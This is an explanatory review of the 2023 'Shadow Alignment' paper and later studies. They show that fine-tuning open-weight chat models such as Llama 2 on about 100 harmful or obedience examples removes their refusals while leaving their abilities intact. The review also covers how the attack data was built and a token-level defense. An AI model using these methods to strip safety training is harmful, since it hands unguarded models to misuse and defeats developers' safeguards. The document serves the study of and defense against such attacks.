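# Shadow Alignment (Yang et al., 2023): removing the safety training of open language models with 100 examples

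## Before October 2023: safety training in open models and the question the authors asked

In October 2023, Yang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Shadow Alignment* that further training on 100 question-answer pairs made eight freely downloadable chat models from five organizations answer nearly all of a set of forbidden test questions. The altered models, which the authors call shadow models, did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

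### How a chat model learns to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining today's large models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer people, and may continue a question with more questions.

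Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, turns the base model into a chat model. In instruction tuning, the dataset pairs requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model's own answers. People compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the chat model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

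Safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, uses the same techniques. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its Llama 2 family, which includes two of the eight models. Annotators wrote prompts they thought would provoke unsafe answers, then wrote the safe answers the model should give. After a few thousand such demonstrations, Meta switched to RLHF, with a separate scoring model for safety. It also used context distillation, in which the model answered risky prompts that began with an instruction to be responsible, then trained on its own safer answers with the instruction removed. RLHF used about 100,000 samples of safety data and about 900,000 of helpfulness data. When asked for a scam email, an early version of the model wrote one, while a later version declined and called the request unethical.

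This training did not erase what the model had already learned. Meta's team chose not to scrub toxic text from the pretraining data, partly because a model that has seen such text can do more, including detecting hate speech. They also observed that models pretrained on lightly filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. A model trained to refuse a harmful request could therefore still contain the knowledge needed to answer it.

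### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can back up the model's refusals by filtering inputs and outputs, watching for misuse, closing accounts and replacing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that these options mostly disappear with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Users can switch off any filter the developer ships with the model, and no central party can monitor how they use it.

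The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies keep working whatever OpenAI does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for the same reason, and adds that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

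After releasing a model's weights, a developer depends on the protections it built into them beforehand. For the chat models of 2023, that mainly meant safety alignment, and whether it would hold up against someone who had the weights was a practical question.

### The question, and why a small answer was plausible

Safety research at the time mostly attacked models with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks do not change the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024) describes the resulting gap in existing safety methods, which restricted harmful behavior while a model was in use but did not cover the risks of letting users fine-tune it.

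Yang and colleagues asked how much data it takes to undo a model's safety alignment by harmful fine-tuning, and whether the model stays useful afterward. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that weakens or removes a model's refusals. Usefulness matters because a model that answers everything but can no longer reason would be of little help to a wrongdoer.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect that a small number of examples would be enough. In *LIMA*, published in May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers, with no RLHF. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in 43% of comparisons. *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that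 alignment teaches it which format to use with people.

A smaller result in the same paper bears more directly on refusals. For 13 of the 1,000 examples, the authors wrote responses that partly or fully refused a toxic or malevolent request. The model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. If 13 examples can teach a model a rough habit of refusing, 100 might plausibly remove one. The inference is loose, though, because Llama 2's chat models had received thousands of times more safety data than this model, and their habit of refusing might have been much harder to remove.

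The hypothesis itself remains in dispute, largely because nobody had said exactly what "knowledge" or "format" meant. Critics pointed to tasks on which performance keeps improving with a great deal of further training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a measurable version. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target with the model's help:

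C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, is at least δ }

Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the true minimum length, so the authors built working programs and used their lengths, including any training data or changed parameters, as upper bounds. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Base models sometimes needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance.

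Those tasks did not include refusal, but the last finding fits a choice Yang and colleagues had made in 2023. They worked on chat models instead of base models because a chat model already follows instructions. Harmful fine-tuning only has to change which requests a chat model accepts, whereas a base model would first have to learn to answer requests at all. A base model also has little refusal training to remove, so tests on one could not have shown whether such training lasts.

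The seven authors came from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 October 2023, and it later appeared as a poster at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The preprint covers eight models from the Llama 2, Falcon, InternLM, Baichuan 2 and Vicuna families. The workshop abstract raises the total to nine models from six organizations by including ChatGPT-3.5, whose weights are not public but which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its own service.

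### Building the training examples

The authors used other language models to write both the questions and the answers. They started with 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time. Xinyue Shen and colleagues had used the same list in *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts. GPT-4 wrote questions for each scenario, and an older model with weaker safeguards answered them. This produced 11,692 unique questions with two answers each, for a total of 23,384 question-answer pairs.

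Language models produce near-duplicates when they write questions in bulk, and even a few would reduce the variety in a set of 100. The authors therefore clustered the questions by similarity to reduce the number of near-duplicates. They made training sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 pairs, and checked the set of 100 by hand.

Machine-written answers were used partly because they were cheaper and partly because answers from a single model share a tone and layout. Zhou and colleagues had also wanted varied requests with answers in one consistent style. They gathered 600 of their 1,000 examples automatically from the websites Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote another 200 themselves, which they called laborious. In their experiments, more varied requests and better answers improved the model, while adding more of the same kind of material did little. These results suggest that a small set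 of varied requests with uniform answers would suit anyone trying to change a model's behavior cheaply, whether for good or harmful purposes.

### How malicious the examples were

The paper calls its training data "malicious", and the word is plainly right for part of the data. But a usage policy lists what a company does not want its product used for, and harm is only one reason to prohibit a use. OpenAI restricted tailored legal and financial advice when no qualified person reviewed it, and it did not want its models diagnosing illnesses. People ask lawyers, banks and doctors many questions in these categories every day.

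The baseline results in *Do Anything Now* give an idea of how much the scenarios differ. The study also used GPT-4 to write questions, 30 for each scenario, and asked several models each question five times without a jailbreak. The table shows how often GPT-4 answered and how Yang and colleagues used each scenario.

| Scenario | Share of plain questions GPT-4 answered | Use in *Shadow Alignment* |
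|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 97.3% | Training |
| Legal opinion | 80.0% | Training |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | Training |
| Pornography | 79.3% | Training |
| Economic harm | 72.7% | Training |
| Health consultation | 47.3% | Training |
| Government decisions | 41.3% | Training |
| Privacy violation | 22.0% | Training |
| Physical harm | 12.0% | Training |
| Fraud | 9.3% | Training |
| Hate speech | 24.0% | Test only |
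| Malware | 7.3% | Test only |
| Illegal activity | 1.3% | Test only |

GPT-4 answered an average of 54% of the questions across the ten training scenarios and 11% across the three test scenarios. Yang and colleagues used different questions, and their manual check may have removed some harmless ones from the set of 100, so these percentages don't apply directly to their data. They do make it likely that a well-guarded model of the time would have answered a good part of the larger pool anyway.

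In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness across the field. They report that forbidden questions written by language models tend to be repetitive, badly posed, unanswerable or not really forbidden. In one popular set, 24 of 520 prompts ask how to make a bomb. The set from *Do Anything Now* includes a request to say whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", with no symptoms given. Another of their examples asks a model to review a lease and say whether it is fair, which models do without any jailbreak.

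The authors' label, "malicious", has some justification. Meta's safety guidelines for *Llama 2* included "unqualified advice" on medical, financial and legal questions as a category alongside crime and hate. Under those guidelines, a response was supposed to explain the risks before giving any further information, so an unguarded answer about an investment did go mildly against the models' safety training. Still, "restricted by policy" would describe the whole collection better.

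### The categories kept out of training

The test mostly avoids this problem. Illegal activity, hate speech and malware served as held-out categories, types of forbidden question that appear in the test but never in training. Refusals in these categories are among the easiest to defend, so harmless questions about leases and savings can't easily explain a high violation rate (the share of forbidden test questions that a model answers instead of refusing).

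Holding out some categories also tests whether the models learned more than the specific examples. A model could learn from its 100 examples that financial advice and adult content are now acceptable, but still refuse to write malware. It could also memorize the training answers and be unable to answer questions on other subjects. The shadow models instead answered almost every question in the held-out categories. They had probably learned to comply in general, including on topics the examples didn't cover. The substance of their answers can hardly have come from the 100 examples, so it must have been in the models already, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

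It is less certain how far the models had to generalize, because the scenarios overlap. Fraud was a training category and covers scams, which are also illegal, and physical harm includes weapons development. GPT-4 also wrote both the training and test questions, so their phrasing was probably similar even where the subject changed. A stricter experiment would have used test questions from another source, or trained the models only on the advice scenarios and then tested them on malware. The second option would also have shown whether the plainly harmful examples were needed.

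## October 2023: what the experiments found and how far the evidence reaches

Yang and colleagues tested each model on 200 questions picked at random from the three held-out categories. They asked every question three times and averaged the results. They first filtered the responses with text-matching rules, then checked the rest by hand, because some responses opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. Meta's testers had seen the same pattern in early versions of *Llama 2*, which would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it after a phrase like "With that said".

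The table gives the violation rates before and after harmful fine-tuning on 100 examples, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Developer | Violation rate before | Violation rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Meta | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | Meta | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Falcon-7B | Technology Innovation Institute | 25.5% | 99.0% |
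| InternLM-7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 14.0% | 99.0% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Baichuan | 18.0% | 98.0% |
| Baichuan 2-13B | Baichuan | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS | 18.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | 8.0% | 98.5% |

Chance can't explain increases of this size, but it can easily explain the small differences among the shadow models. Llama 2-13B's 99.5% amounts to about 199 answers out of 200. A 95% Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates that fit such a sample. With p for the observed share, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96, the formula is:

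(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.995 and n = 200, this comes to (1.0046 ± 0.0137) / 1.0192, or roughly 97.2% to 99.9%. The lowest rate in the last column, 98.0%, has an interval of about 95.0% to 99.2%. The two intervals overlap, so the test can't show that one shadow model was more compliant than another. The original Llama 2 models answered none of the 200 questions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

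These intervals account only for chance in picking the 200 questions from the authors' machine-written pool. The authors also scored how harmful the responses were on several outside question sets, including 178 requests for hateful content and 100 about physical safety, but the violation rates in their tables don't include those sets.

### How the amount of data mattered

The authors repeated the experiment on Llama 2-13B with different numbers of examples.

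| Training examples | 0 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 0.0% | 93.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fifty examples produced most of the effect. The interval for the 93.0% result with 50 examples runs from about 89% to 96%, just below the interval for the 99.5% result with 100, so the next 50 examples probably helped too. Beyond 100 examples there was almost nothing left to gain, and *Shadow Alignment* reports that the model's usefulness declined as the training set grew, as measured by TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

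The smallest set had 50 examples, so the experiment does not show how few would have been enough. It also covers only one model, and a model with initially weaker refusals might have needed fewer examples.

### What happened to the models' abilities

Yang et al. compared each shadow model with its original on six standard tests. Average scores changed little. Llama 2-13B's average fell from 55.8 to 55.1, and InternLM-7B's rose from 46.2 to 48.8. The largest fall was one point, for Vicuna-7B.

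Rises and falls can cancel out in an average, and some individual scores changed much more than the averages did. The next table gives the largest fall and the largest rise on each test, in percentage points.

| Test | Ability | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 0.5 (Vicuna-7B) | 0.4 (Llama 2-7B) |
| GSM | School mathematics | 3.0 (Baichuan 2-13B) | 0.9 (Falcon-7B) |
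| BBH | Reasoning | 6.4 (Falcon-7B) | 8.3 (Baichuan 2-13B) |
| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 languages | 4.7 (Baichuan 2-7B) | 5.3 (InternLM-7B) |
| BoolQ | Reading comprehension | 1.3 (Llama 2-13B) | 5.3 (InternLM-7B) |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 6.3 (Baichuan 2-7B) | 4.3 (Falcon-7B) |

Falcon's reasoning score fell by almost a quarter, from 27.2 to 20.8, but its average rose because it gained on common sense and languages. Baichuan 2-7B fell from 74.1 to 67.8 on common sense, while its reasoning score rose from 35.7 to 43.6. In mathematics, seven of the eight models did slightly worse. Each lost at most three points, but the consistency of the losses suggests a small real decline.

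The authors suggest that safety alignment had restricted some of the models' abilities and that harmful fine-tuning restored them. That would explain why some scores rose, but not why others fell. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning changed how the models format their answers. The reasoning test counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so a change of format can raise or lower the score even if the model reasons just as well as before. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, which makes it hard to choose between the two explanations.

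Falcon adds little to the evidence that knowledge survived the attack, because its MMLU scores before (26.0) and after (26.3) were both close to the 25 expected from random guessing among four options. Most of the evidence comes from the stronger models. Llama 2-13B's MMLU score changed by at most 0.1 points, and Baichuan 2-13B's by at most 0.2.

Test scores don't show whether a model still gives sensible replies to ordinary requests, so Yang et al. checked this with 780 prompts from four existing collections. GPT-4 compared the shadow models' replies with those of the originals, and a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, rated each reply from 0 to 1. Neither method showed an obvious difference. On one of the collections, GPT-4's choices agreed with a human annotator's in 95% of cases, which gives some reason to trust its assessments of everyday replies.

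### Longer conversations

Each training example was a single question and answer in English. To see whether the effect lasted through a conversation, two annotators continued the exchanges from 30 held-out questions for up to four turns. In 28 of the 30 conversations, the response at the second turn was still unsafe. "Shadow Alignment" reports a slight decline at the third and fourth turns. The conversations stopped there because the models could not handle much longer texts.

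The authors included only conversations in which the first answer was unsafe, so the result measures how long unsafe behavior lasted once it had begun. The shadow models refused so rarely that this selection can't have changed the result much. The small sample matters more, since 28 out of 30 has a Wilson interval of about 79% to 98%. They also give no figures for the original models in the same kind of conversation. Meta had found that longer conversations produced more unsafe responses across all the models it tested, so some of the effect might have appeared without any harmful fine-tuning.

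The authors guess that the original chat training had already taught the models to hold a conversation, and that the new examples changed what they were willing to say. This fits their earlier reason for choosing chat models over base models.

### Chinese and French

Yang et al. then translated the 200 test questions into Chinese and French with Google Translate and asked them of the two 13-billion-parameter models, one from Meta and one from Baichuan.

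| Model | Language | Violation rate before | Violation rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | English | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | Chinese | 19.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2-13B | French | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Baichuan 2-13B | English | 19.0% | 99.5% |
| Baichuan 2-13B | Chinese | 7.0% | 88.0% |
| Baichuan 2-13B | French | 17.5% | 97.0% |

The paper's text gives the wrong original rates for Llama 2. It compares the model's 98.5% and 92.5% with original rates of 19.0% and 17.5%, but the correct original rates are 19.5% and 19.0%. The 17.5% figure is Baichuan's rate in French. The error doesn't change the conclusion.

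Training on English examples weakened refusals in other languages, though Llama 2's refusals in those languages were weaker to begin with. The original model refused every question in English but answered nearly one in five in Chinese and French. Only 0.13% of its pretraining text was Chinese and 0.16% French, and Meta warned that its performance outside English "remains fragile". In one reply printed in the paper, the original Llama 2-13B agreed in French to help, then switched to English and declined.

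Baichuan's results suggest the transfer was sometimes incomplete. The original model refused most reliably in Chinese, and the shadow model still refused about 24 of the 200 Chinese questions, compared with one in English. That gap is too large to be sampling error. Refusals in a language that a model handles well may be harder to remove with examples in another language, but two models and two translated test sets are too few to establish this.

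### How harmful the answers were

A violation rate counts answers even when they are wrong, vague or useless, so Yang et al. also asked the two annotators to rate how harmful the shadow model's responses were on a five-point scale. The annotators rated 76% as extremely harmful, 18% as very harmful, 4% as moderately harmful and 2% as a little harmful.

An automatic measure in the same paper gives a very different impression. In another experiment on Llama 2-13B, Yang et al. kept the number of examples at 100 but drew them from two, four, eight or ten of the training categories.

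| Categories used in training | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score | 0.0138 | 0.0142 | 0.0148 | 0.0153 |
| Human preference score | 0.9766 | 0.9746 | 0.9660 | 0.9613 |

The paper's table does not give the scale of either score. Elsewhere the paper describes scoring responses with OpenAI's content moderation service, which rates a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories, and using the highest of the 11 scores. If the harmfulness figures come from this service, the answers scored about 1.5% of the maximum, even though the annotators had called three quarters of such answers extremely harmful.

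Both results could be accurate. The service's main categories were hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. They did not include malware or advice on breaking the law, which made up two of the three held-out categories, so a politely worded guide to a computer crime could score close to zero. The annotators may have been reacting to the seriousness of the request as well as to what the answer would enable someone to do.

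Neither measure shows whether the instructions would have worked. One sample answer in the paper, to a question about nuclear weapons, consists of general headings that are common knowledge, while some others are more specific. Experts in each subject would have had to judge the answers to determine how much help they offered.

The human ratings would also be more convincing if Yang and colleagues had reported how often their two annotators agreed. For the original Llama 2 models, Meta had three people rate each response, took the majority view and reported an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

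Training on examples from only two categories produced a harmfulness score about 90% as high as training on examples from ten. This suggests that the examples did not need to cover a wide range of topics, which would fit a model learning to comply in general. But "Shadow Alignment" does not report violation rates for these models, or the original model's score on the same scale, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

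The toxicity results need similar care. Yang et al. tested five models on 964 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection designed to detect hateful language about different groups, and toxicity increased in all of them. The paper reports a thirtyfold increase for Llama 2-13B, but this started from almost nothing, since Meta's own ToxiGen result for that chat model was 0.00%. For instance, a rise from one toxic response to 30 among 964 prompts would be thirtyfold but would reach only about 3%. Meta's base model of the same size, which had no safety alignment, produced toxic text 26% of the time.

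### How well protected the models had been

The paper's main results table also has a "safety data" column, meant to show how much training the 100 examples had undone. It lists 100,000 examples for Llama 2, 200,000 for Baichuan 2, 125,000 for Vicuna, 70,000 for InternLM and "unknown" for Falcon. The developers' documents show that these figures do not all count the same thing.

The label is right for Llama 2 and broadly right for Baichuan. According to *Baichuan 2* (2023), ten specialists with a background in internet security led a team of 50 contractors in trying to provoke unsafe responses, which produced 200,000 attack prompts. The developers counted their more than 100,000 general fine-tuning samples separately.

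Vicuna's figure, by contrast, counts ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* describes the training data as around 125,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, and Vicuna probably learned to refuse by imitating the refusals in them. *Shadow Alignment* gives no source for InternLM's 70,000. The developers' report, *InternLM*, lists Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University among the institutions behind the model family. Four of *Shadow Alignment*'s seven authors worked at one or the other, so the number may have come from colleagues.

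Falcon seems to have had no dedicated safety training. In its documentation for *falcon-7b-instruct*, the Technology Innovation Institute lists general chat and instruction data plus some web text, and recommends that users develop their own guardrails. The original model already answered a quarter of the forbidden questions. Shadow alignment raised that to 99.0%, which shows that the model had refused some questions before but provides little evidence about how well deliberate safety alignment holds up.

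Even where the figures include safety data, they don't reliably show how strongly a model refused. Baichuan 2-13B had twice as many safety examples as Llama 2-13B by this count, yet it answered 19% of the English questions while Llama 2 answered none. Baichuan's own safety test had scored Baichuan higher, at 97.5% safe against 92.3% for Llama 2, mainly because of a wide gap on politically or socially "sensitive topics". A model's measured safety depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

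The two Llama 2 models are therefore the best evidence in the paper. They had extensive safety alignment, refused every English test question before the fine-tuning and answered nearly all of them afterward. The other models show that the method also worked on models with different designs and weaker protections. However, the eight models are not fully independent tests, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, so four of the eight come from the same family of base models.

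### Larger models and a missing comparison

All eight models had 7 or 13 billion parameters. Yang et al. left larger models for later because of hardware limits, so their results could not show whether size offered any protection. In *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024) reduced the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1% on two tests.

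The 2023 paper also reports no trial in which the same models were trained on 100 harmless question-answer pairs. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the damage came from the harmful content of the examples and how much any further training would have caused.

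## Late 2023 to 2025: how other studies confirmed and explained the result

One day after *Shadow Alignment* appeared, Xiangyu Qi and six co-authors posted *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which reached much the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, one of the eight models in *Shadow Alignment*, and the private model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they accessed through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

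To measure the damage, they collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of responses that received a 5, before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
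| 10 examples of obedience, best result | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20. The obedience examples contained nothing harmful and only trained the model to take on the identity of an assistant that always obeys. None of the moderation tools tested flagged these examples. OpenAI's checks on uploaded data also let the 100 harmful examples through. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing.

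Llama 2-7B's 80.0% is not directly comparable to the 98.5% in *Shadow Alignment*, because Qi's team counted only responses with the highest harmfulness score, while Yang and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal. The two studies also used different questions.

### Damage from harmless data

*Shadow Alignment* did not include a trial with harmless examples, but the last three rows of the table show results from such training. Ordinary training data weakened refusals even though it wasn't meant to, but much less than harmful examples did. These harmless datasets contained thousands of examples, so they don't show what 100 harmless ones would do.

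Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, later trained models on 100 everyday examples from Alpaca. The share of harmful requests that received unsafe responses rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training can therefore cause a large loss of refusals even without harmful content.

But the harmless examples damaged the models' abilities more. Llama 3.1's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6 to 55.0, whereas none of the shadow models had lost more than half a point. The result also depended on the training method. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, the same 100 examples left Llama 3.1 at 2.4%. The models and training methods differed from those used in 2023, so the comparison can't show how much of the original effect came from harmful content.

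### Why one paper drew more attention

The two papers of October 2023 complement each other. Yang and colleagues tested more open models than Qi's team did, and also tested for the effect in longer conversations and other languages. Qi's team showed that keeping the weights private did not protect a model if the company let customers fine-tune it, and that well-meaning customers could weaken its refusals by accident.

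Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about RLHF, compared them that month in *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. He noted that *Shadow Alignment* had come out first but had received less attention. He guessed that, apart from the usual advantages of affiliation and personal networks, this was because the paper did not test OpenAI's fine-tuning service or release a benchmark.

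Later research gives his second reason some support. Qi's 330 requests became a standard test called HEx-PHI, which Guo and colleagues were still using in 2026, and studies that use a benchmark cite its source. In parallel work, Lermen and Rogers-Smith altered a 70-billion-parameter model, which then did as well as the original on two tests of general ability.

### Why a few examples are enough

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the leading explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which ICLR (2025) named one of that year's three outstanding papers. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer, and they call this shallow safety alignment.

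A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. For a request x and a harmful answer h that begins with the token h₁, the probability of the whole answer is:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making the model very unlikely to start one. The model would still finish the answer if something else supplied the opening.

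Standard safety training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. The sample refusals that people write refuse from the start, so they don't show the model how to stop after it has begun to help. In RLHF, once the model reliably opens its answers with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings for the training to correct.

Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2-7B began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Although this model had no safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had begun.

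Conversely, when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model continued with harmful content in 42.1% of cases. Given the first 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

To see where safety training had changed the models, they compared the chat and base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token w the same probability, and grows as they disagree:

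D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p and q are the probabilities from the chat and base models. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

This helps explain the speed of harmful fine-tuning. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, or loss, which for a sample answer y adds up over its tokens:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Suppose a chat model gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of one in a thousand, and a later word a probability of one half. The first word contributes about 6.9 to the loss and the later word about 0.7. Fine-tuning therefore pushes the model mostly to change the opening of its answers, where safety training also had most of its effect. In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama 2-7B's chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates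 to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

### Protecting the opening words

If the first tokens matter this much, then holding them in place during fine-tuning should preserve refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by changing how strongly each token influences the training. They multiplied its usual effect by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ Δₜ), with Δₜ = log P_original(yₜ) − log P_new(yₜ)

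The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint. Before fine-tuning, the two models are the same, so Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1. As the new model makes a token more likely than the original did, the weight falls and that token has less effect on training.

The constraints were stronger for the first five tokens. With these settings, once the new model makes one of the second to fifth tokens ten times as likely as before, the weight falls to about 2%. From the sixth token onward, the same change leaves it at about 89%.

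After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 88.9% of Llama 2-7B's answers were harmful, compared with 4.6% under the constraint. The model could still learn useful tasks with the constraint, scoring 50.1 instead of 51.7 in summarizing conversations, but only 37.4% instead of 41.7% in school mathematics.

The remedy works only if whoever runs the training applies it. OpenAI could require its customers to use it, but it does not protect against the attack in *Shadow Alignment*, because there the attacker runs the training.

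Another experiment in the same paper suggests that shallowness is not the whole explanation. The researchers trained Llama 2-7B's chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. Starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens then produced a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. Harmful fine-tuning still undid the model's safety training, though in several cases less thoroughly than before. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment was necessary but not sufficient for stronger defenses.

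### Knowledge that stays in place

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain et al. (2023) studied how fine-tuning changes a model's abilities, using artificial tasks whose rules they knew exactly. Fine-tuning rarely altered what a model could do. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that changed whether the model used an ability, and further training on a related task could bring the ability back after a few updates.

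If refusal is such a wrapper, harmful fine-tuning would remove it and leave the knowledge beneath it. That would explain why the shadow models' knowledge scores barely changed and how the models could answer questions about malware without having seen any during fine-tuning. However, artificial tasks are very different from a chat model's refusals.

Guo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in chat models. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the researchers estimated which words each layer favored as the model began its answer. After training on harmless data, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew more and ended up stronger. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero.

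Some of their other evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that activity determines the next word almost directly, so copying it would restore the preference whatever had gone wrong in earlier layers. Starting answers with a refusal also reduced unsafe responses, which they took as a sign that the safety training had survived. But the base models in the 2024 experiment, which had no safety training, had responded in the same way.

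Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility by the amount of data behind each stage of training. Lambert had made a similar point in Interconnects, where he noted that safety training used thousands of times less computing power than pretraining. In Ji and colleagues' theory, a model behaves like springs joined end to end. When further training disturbs it, the change in its fit to each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

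size₁ × change₁ ≈ size₂ × change₂

If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should change about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats the model as a program for compressing text and makes simplifying assumptions about the data, so the exact ratio should not be taken literally.

### How well the accounts fit the 2023 results

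Shallow alignment fits the results on held-out categories particularly well. If a model opens nearly all its refusals with the same few words, training it not to use them on questions about fraud can also stop it from refusing questions about malware. Shallow alignment also fits the preserved abilities, since a change concentrated in the opening words need not affect much else. But it does not explain why some of the shadow models' reasoning and common-sense scores moved by several points.

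The wrapper account also fits the preserved abilities, but it does not by itself explain why training on some forbidden topics should remove refusals on all of them. The theory based on data size explains why 100 examples can outweigh 100,000. It explains less well why the shadow models still gave good replies to everyday requests, because the ability to follow instructions also comes from a relatively small dataset and might be expected to fade along with the refusals. That ability may have survived because the harmful examples were themselves questions with direct answers, so they gave the models more practice at following instructions.

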